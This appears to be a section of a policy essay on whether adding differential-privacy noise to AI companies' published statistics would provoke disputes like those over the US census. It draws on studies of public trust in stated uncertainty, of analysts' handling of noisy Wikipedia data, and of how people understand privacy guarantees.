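Abdu and colleagues describe how the census change also gave computer scientists more influence over how the Bureau protected its data, while demographers and political advocates found they no longer had the expertise to follow the method. Noise in AI evaluations would be less disruptive in this way, because many of the people who read them closely are already computer scientists. But a novelist reading a noisy table of training data would, much like the demographers, struggle to follow how the data was protected.

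Usage statistics are the hardest to check because only the company holds the full records. The AI Observatory's donated conversations offer a partial comparison. Its co-leader, Shayne Longpre, told Guo that "No single company report tells the whole story." Training data are also closed to outsiders. Evaluations are more open, since anyone with access to a model can run a public test on it or write a new one.

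Small differences in census counts can matter because the counts feed into formulas that distribute money. Nextgov's *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022) describes how Carnegie Mellon University researchers found that data errors sent federal funding for school districts with many children from low-income families to the wrong places. Little comparable depends on whether 40% or 41% of ChatGPT messages concern work.

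Safety thresholds are different because noise can put a published count on the wrong side of them. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 40 of 200 dangerous tasks. A model that completes 42 should get them, but with noise at ε = 0.5 its published count would fall below 40 about 18% of the time. Readers would have good reason to object, and the sensible remedy would be to give a regulator the exact count.

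A repeat of the census dispute therefore seems most likely over evaluation results, especially if a well-known test switched from exact scores to noisy ones. It seems least likely over usage statistics. Although these are hard to check, no exact versions were published before, and people seldom use them for decisions that depend on small differences.

### Who reads the figures, and what can they do?

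Readers of AI statistics also differ from one another in what they need to know and in what they can do if they doubt a figure.

| Reader | What they must decide | Publisher's interest | Legal duty to publish | Other sources | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census users, for comparison | Where to draw districts or build schools | Accuracy and confidentiality | A count every ten years | Few | Courts and Congress |
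| Regulators | Whether a developer has broken a rule | Avoiding fines and limits | Training-data summaries in the EU and California | Their own tests, company records | Strong where the law provides it, as in the EU |
| Business customers | Which model to buy | Winning the sale | Little that is specific to them | Trials on their own work, independent tests | Contract terms, before they sign |
| Safety researchers | Whether a risk is real or growing | Appearing safe | Some safety reporting in some places | Their own tests, donated conversations | Almost none |
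| Rights holders | Whether to sue or seek a licence | Avoiding payment, keeping secrets | The same training-data summaries | Text that the model reproduces | Court orders, if they sue |
| Users | What to tell a chatbot | Keeping their custom | The same summaries, which cover user data | Few | Requests for their own data in some countries |
| Competitors | What to build or copy | Keeping methods secret | Only what the public receives | Tests of the rival's model | None |

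Business customers can avoid much of the problem by testing models themselves, whereas a town has no similar way to replace the census. A company choosing a model to answer customer complaints could try it on 400 past cases and learn its success rate to within about five percentage points. This estimate would be less precise than many published scores, but it would measure performance on the task the company cares about.

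Regulators can sometimes demand exact records, so noise in a public table need not affect their decisions. Safety researchers can run their own tests on released models, but they depend on the company for data about real users. Rights holders mostly want information about particular works, which is what noise is designed to hide. They would probably object most strongly to a noisy table, and with good reason.

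Competitors gain if customers doubt a rival's figures, so they might exaggerate how much the noise matters, as politicians exploited the experts' disagreement over House seats in the 1920s. Fear of competitors also gives companies a reason to withhold figures, and differential privacy does little to ease it. Clark, Garfinkel and claffy conclude in *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy* that it is poorly suited to protecting firms' secrets in industry-wide statistics.

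An industry may have only a few firms, one of them much larger than the rest, which makes it hard to hide a firm's participation and still publish an accurate total. Suppose five AI developers pool their records and find 100 security incidents, 60 of them at one company. Hiding whether that company took part, at ε = 1, would require noise with a scale of at least 60. The published total could then easily be off by more than 100.

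### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Publishers often fear that readers will trust a figure less once they learn that it is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

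The team then combined the results of its four online experiments. The table shows the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with readers who saw no mention of uncertainty.

| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A figure with a range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A figure with a vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A drop of 0.15 is small. About 56% of readers who saw no range trusted the number more than the average reader who saw one did. If the range had made no difference, that figure would be 50%. For the vague sentence, it is about 71%. The range had no clear effect on trust in the source.

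In the last experiment, 1,531 readers of the live BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Some versions gave the rate as 3.9%, and one added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers noticed the uncertainty, but van der Bles and colleagues found no significant effect on their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. These readers had chosen to take part and already thought well of the statisticians, so they may have been unusually forgiving.

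A larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), produced similar results. It surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague caveat lowered it by 0.26 points. Only the caveat significantly reduced trust in the people who produced the number. In a second study of 2,309 people in Britain, the range had no significant effect on either kind of trust.

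Neither study found that admitting uncertainty increased trust. Publishers who state their errors honestly can therefore expect to lose little trust, but not to gain any. Averages may hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

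These experiments suggest that AI companies should give a range for the noise they add, which OpenAI does not do for Signals. A note that a company has "added noise to protect privacy" resembles the vague sentence that did the most harm in the experiments.

The experiments are a limited guide to the census dispute because the uncertainty in them came from incomplete knowledge, not from deliberate changes to the figures. Participants also read one short text and had nothing to lose if the figure was wrong. The results are good evidence that people can accept an uncertain number, but weaker evidence that they would accept a publisher's decision to make a number less accurate.

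### How do data users react to deliberate noise?

The closest test of deliberate noise involves Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes two versions of each page's daily views by country. One rounds every count up to the next 100, and the other uses differential privacy. For *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025), Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues asked 15 people with data analysis experience to work with both. The team chose Wikipedia partly because its data are less politically charged. Sarathy also co-wrote the essay on the census dispute.

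Several participants thought that neither method would limit their work much. They already regarded page views as rough estimates, affected by bots, redirected pages and repeat visits. One said that "Internet data is super messy to begin with". This fits the idea that census users reacted badly because they had thought their figures were exact.

Participants found rounding easier to understand at first, but as they worked they grew more comfortable with the noisy data and less comfortable with the rounded data. The noise usually changed a count by no more than about 36 views and was equally likely to raise or lower it, whereas rounding could add almost 100 views and never subtracted any. Although participants came to prefer noise for analysis, some said they would still show rounded figures to a general audience, because a round number is obviously approximate. This gives some support to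 the Commerce Department's argument that users can see coarsening for themselves.

Fourteen of the 15 participants could state the likely error of a single noisy count, which the documentation gave them, but only three knew how averaging ten days of views affected the uncertainty. Averaging the noisy counts reduces the likely error from about 36 to about 11 (36 divided by √10), because independent errors partly cancel. The guaranteed range for the average of the rounded counts stays as wide as for a single count, because every day's count could be almost 100 too high. Many participants expected the uncertainty to grow in both cases.

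Most of these experienced analysts misjudged the error in a simple average, even with documentation that experts had helped to improve, so technical readers of AI statistics may struggle too. If they make the same mistake, they could dismiss a reliable yearly figure because the monthly ones are noisy. Triedman and colleagues recommend software that calculates the combined error automatically.

People familiar with statistics may also object to added noise. In *Disclosing Economists' Privacy Perspectives*, Williams, Snoke and colleagues (2024) surveyed members of the American Economic Association, who often work with sampling error. Few knew much about differential privacy. Those with an opinion criticized the added noise but disagreed about whether the data needed the protection. The survey was voluntary, so members with strong views may be overrepresented.

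The two studies' results may differ because the economists were judging a general idea, while the Wikipedia group had real data, a stated error and time to practise. Economists may also need precise data more often. Fifteen interviews and a voluntary survey are too little evidence to settle this, but they suggest that being used to error bars will not be enough to make AI researchers accept noise.

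### Can people understand the privacy guarantee?

People whose conversations are in the data instead need to know how much a published statistic could reveal about them, which depends on ε. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to explain this to 963 Americans. Participants imagined wanting to give their manager a bad review in a company survey but fearing the consequences if the manager found out.

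One explanation stated how many of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to believe that the employee had given the bad review, both if the employee took part and if the employee did not. Another added a picture of those 100 reports. A third showed five examples of noisy results for each choice.

Explaining the odds with a picture worked best. Compared with people in a simple scenario without any privacy protection, participants who saw this explanation had about 2.4 times the odds of answering more questions about their risk correctly. For participants who saw examples of noisy results, the odds of doing so were only about a third of those in the simple scenario. A publisher that wants to explain its privacy protection should therefore state the odds rather than rely on sample outputs alone.

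None of the explanations made people feel they understood the protection better than a standard description without ε did. But people who learned about ε were more willing to share their data than those who read the standard description, and they became less willing as the protection weakened. These results suggest that a company could describe the real odds without frightening most users away, at least when the odds are good.

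Accurate figures can also make readers doubt that the data are private. Several people in the Wikipedia study assumed that the noisy data were less private because they were more useful. Triedman and colleagues also describe a release of Israeli birth records that differential privacy already protected. The publishers still removed unique records because the people they consulted did not think the noisy counts looked private enough. Chatbot users might likewise see a very precise figure about health conversations and conclude that the company had exposed someone.

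### Does distrust come before the noise?

Readers may distrust AI companies' statistics whether or not they contain noise. A company benefits when its models look safe, capable and popular, so readers have reason to be suspicious before they see any figures. The Census Bureau gained nothing from making one town look larger than another, so its critics had to explain why it would want to mislead them.

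Recent disputes fit this explanation. OpenAI's FrontierMath score was exact, but readers questioned it because of the company's ties to the test. In part of the census dispute, people also distrusted the Census Bureau before it added the noise.

The British experiments offer some indirect evidence. In one, van der Bles and colleagues had about 1,050 people read about migration from the European Union. Those with negative views of immigration trusted both the number and the civil servants less than others did, but they did not react more strongly to stated uncertainty.

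Deliberate noise from a company could still have a larger effect, because both the company and its critics could use it to dismiss results they dislike. Suppose a company reports that harmful replies fell from 40 to 35 per 100,000 conversations after a scandal, with noise usually within six. A critic could say that the improvement is only noise. If the figure had risen to 45, the company could have said the same about the increase. Nobody outside the company could settle either argument without the exact counts.

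On present evidence, prior distrust is the most plausible explanation for how readers treat companies' figures about themselves. It is a less convincing explanation for how they treat results from independent evaluators such as Gray Swan, which have less to gain from a particular developer's score. If readers objected to noise in an independent evaluator's results, their reaction would be much more like the census dispute.

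### What could prove the analogy wrong?

No participants in the experiments on uncertainty judged a company's statistics about its own product. A direct test would show everyone the same figure and the same range of likely error, but vary whether the figure came from an AI company or a statistical agency and whether the publisher had deliberately added noise. If noise lowered trust equally for both publishers, the alteration itself would be the problem. If readers trusted the company less and noise made no difference, the analogy with the census would fail. The experiment would need about 1,400 people in each of its four groups to reliably detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between noise's effect on trust in the company and its effect on trust in the agency.

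Real publications could also test the analogy. Based on the census case, we would expect regular readers to protest if an established evaluation replaced exact scores with noisy ones, even if the noise were much smaller than the sampling error already in the scores. If readers calmly accepted the noisy scores, that would count against the prediction, provided that they had noticed the change and used the scores for real decisions.

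Signals provides the opposite test because it has contained noise since its launch. If the analogy holds, readers will argue about what OpenAI leaves out, how it classifies messages and whether it can be trusted, but not much about the noise. If they object mainly to the noise, that would show that people can object to it even when it hasn't replaced statistics they thought were exact.

A company could also let an outside auditor compare its noisy figures with the exact ones and publish the result. If the lack of a usable check causes much of the distrust, readers who know about the audit should trust the figures more than readers who don't. If both groups are equally suspicious, either the missing check was not the main cause or readers do not trust the auditor.
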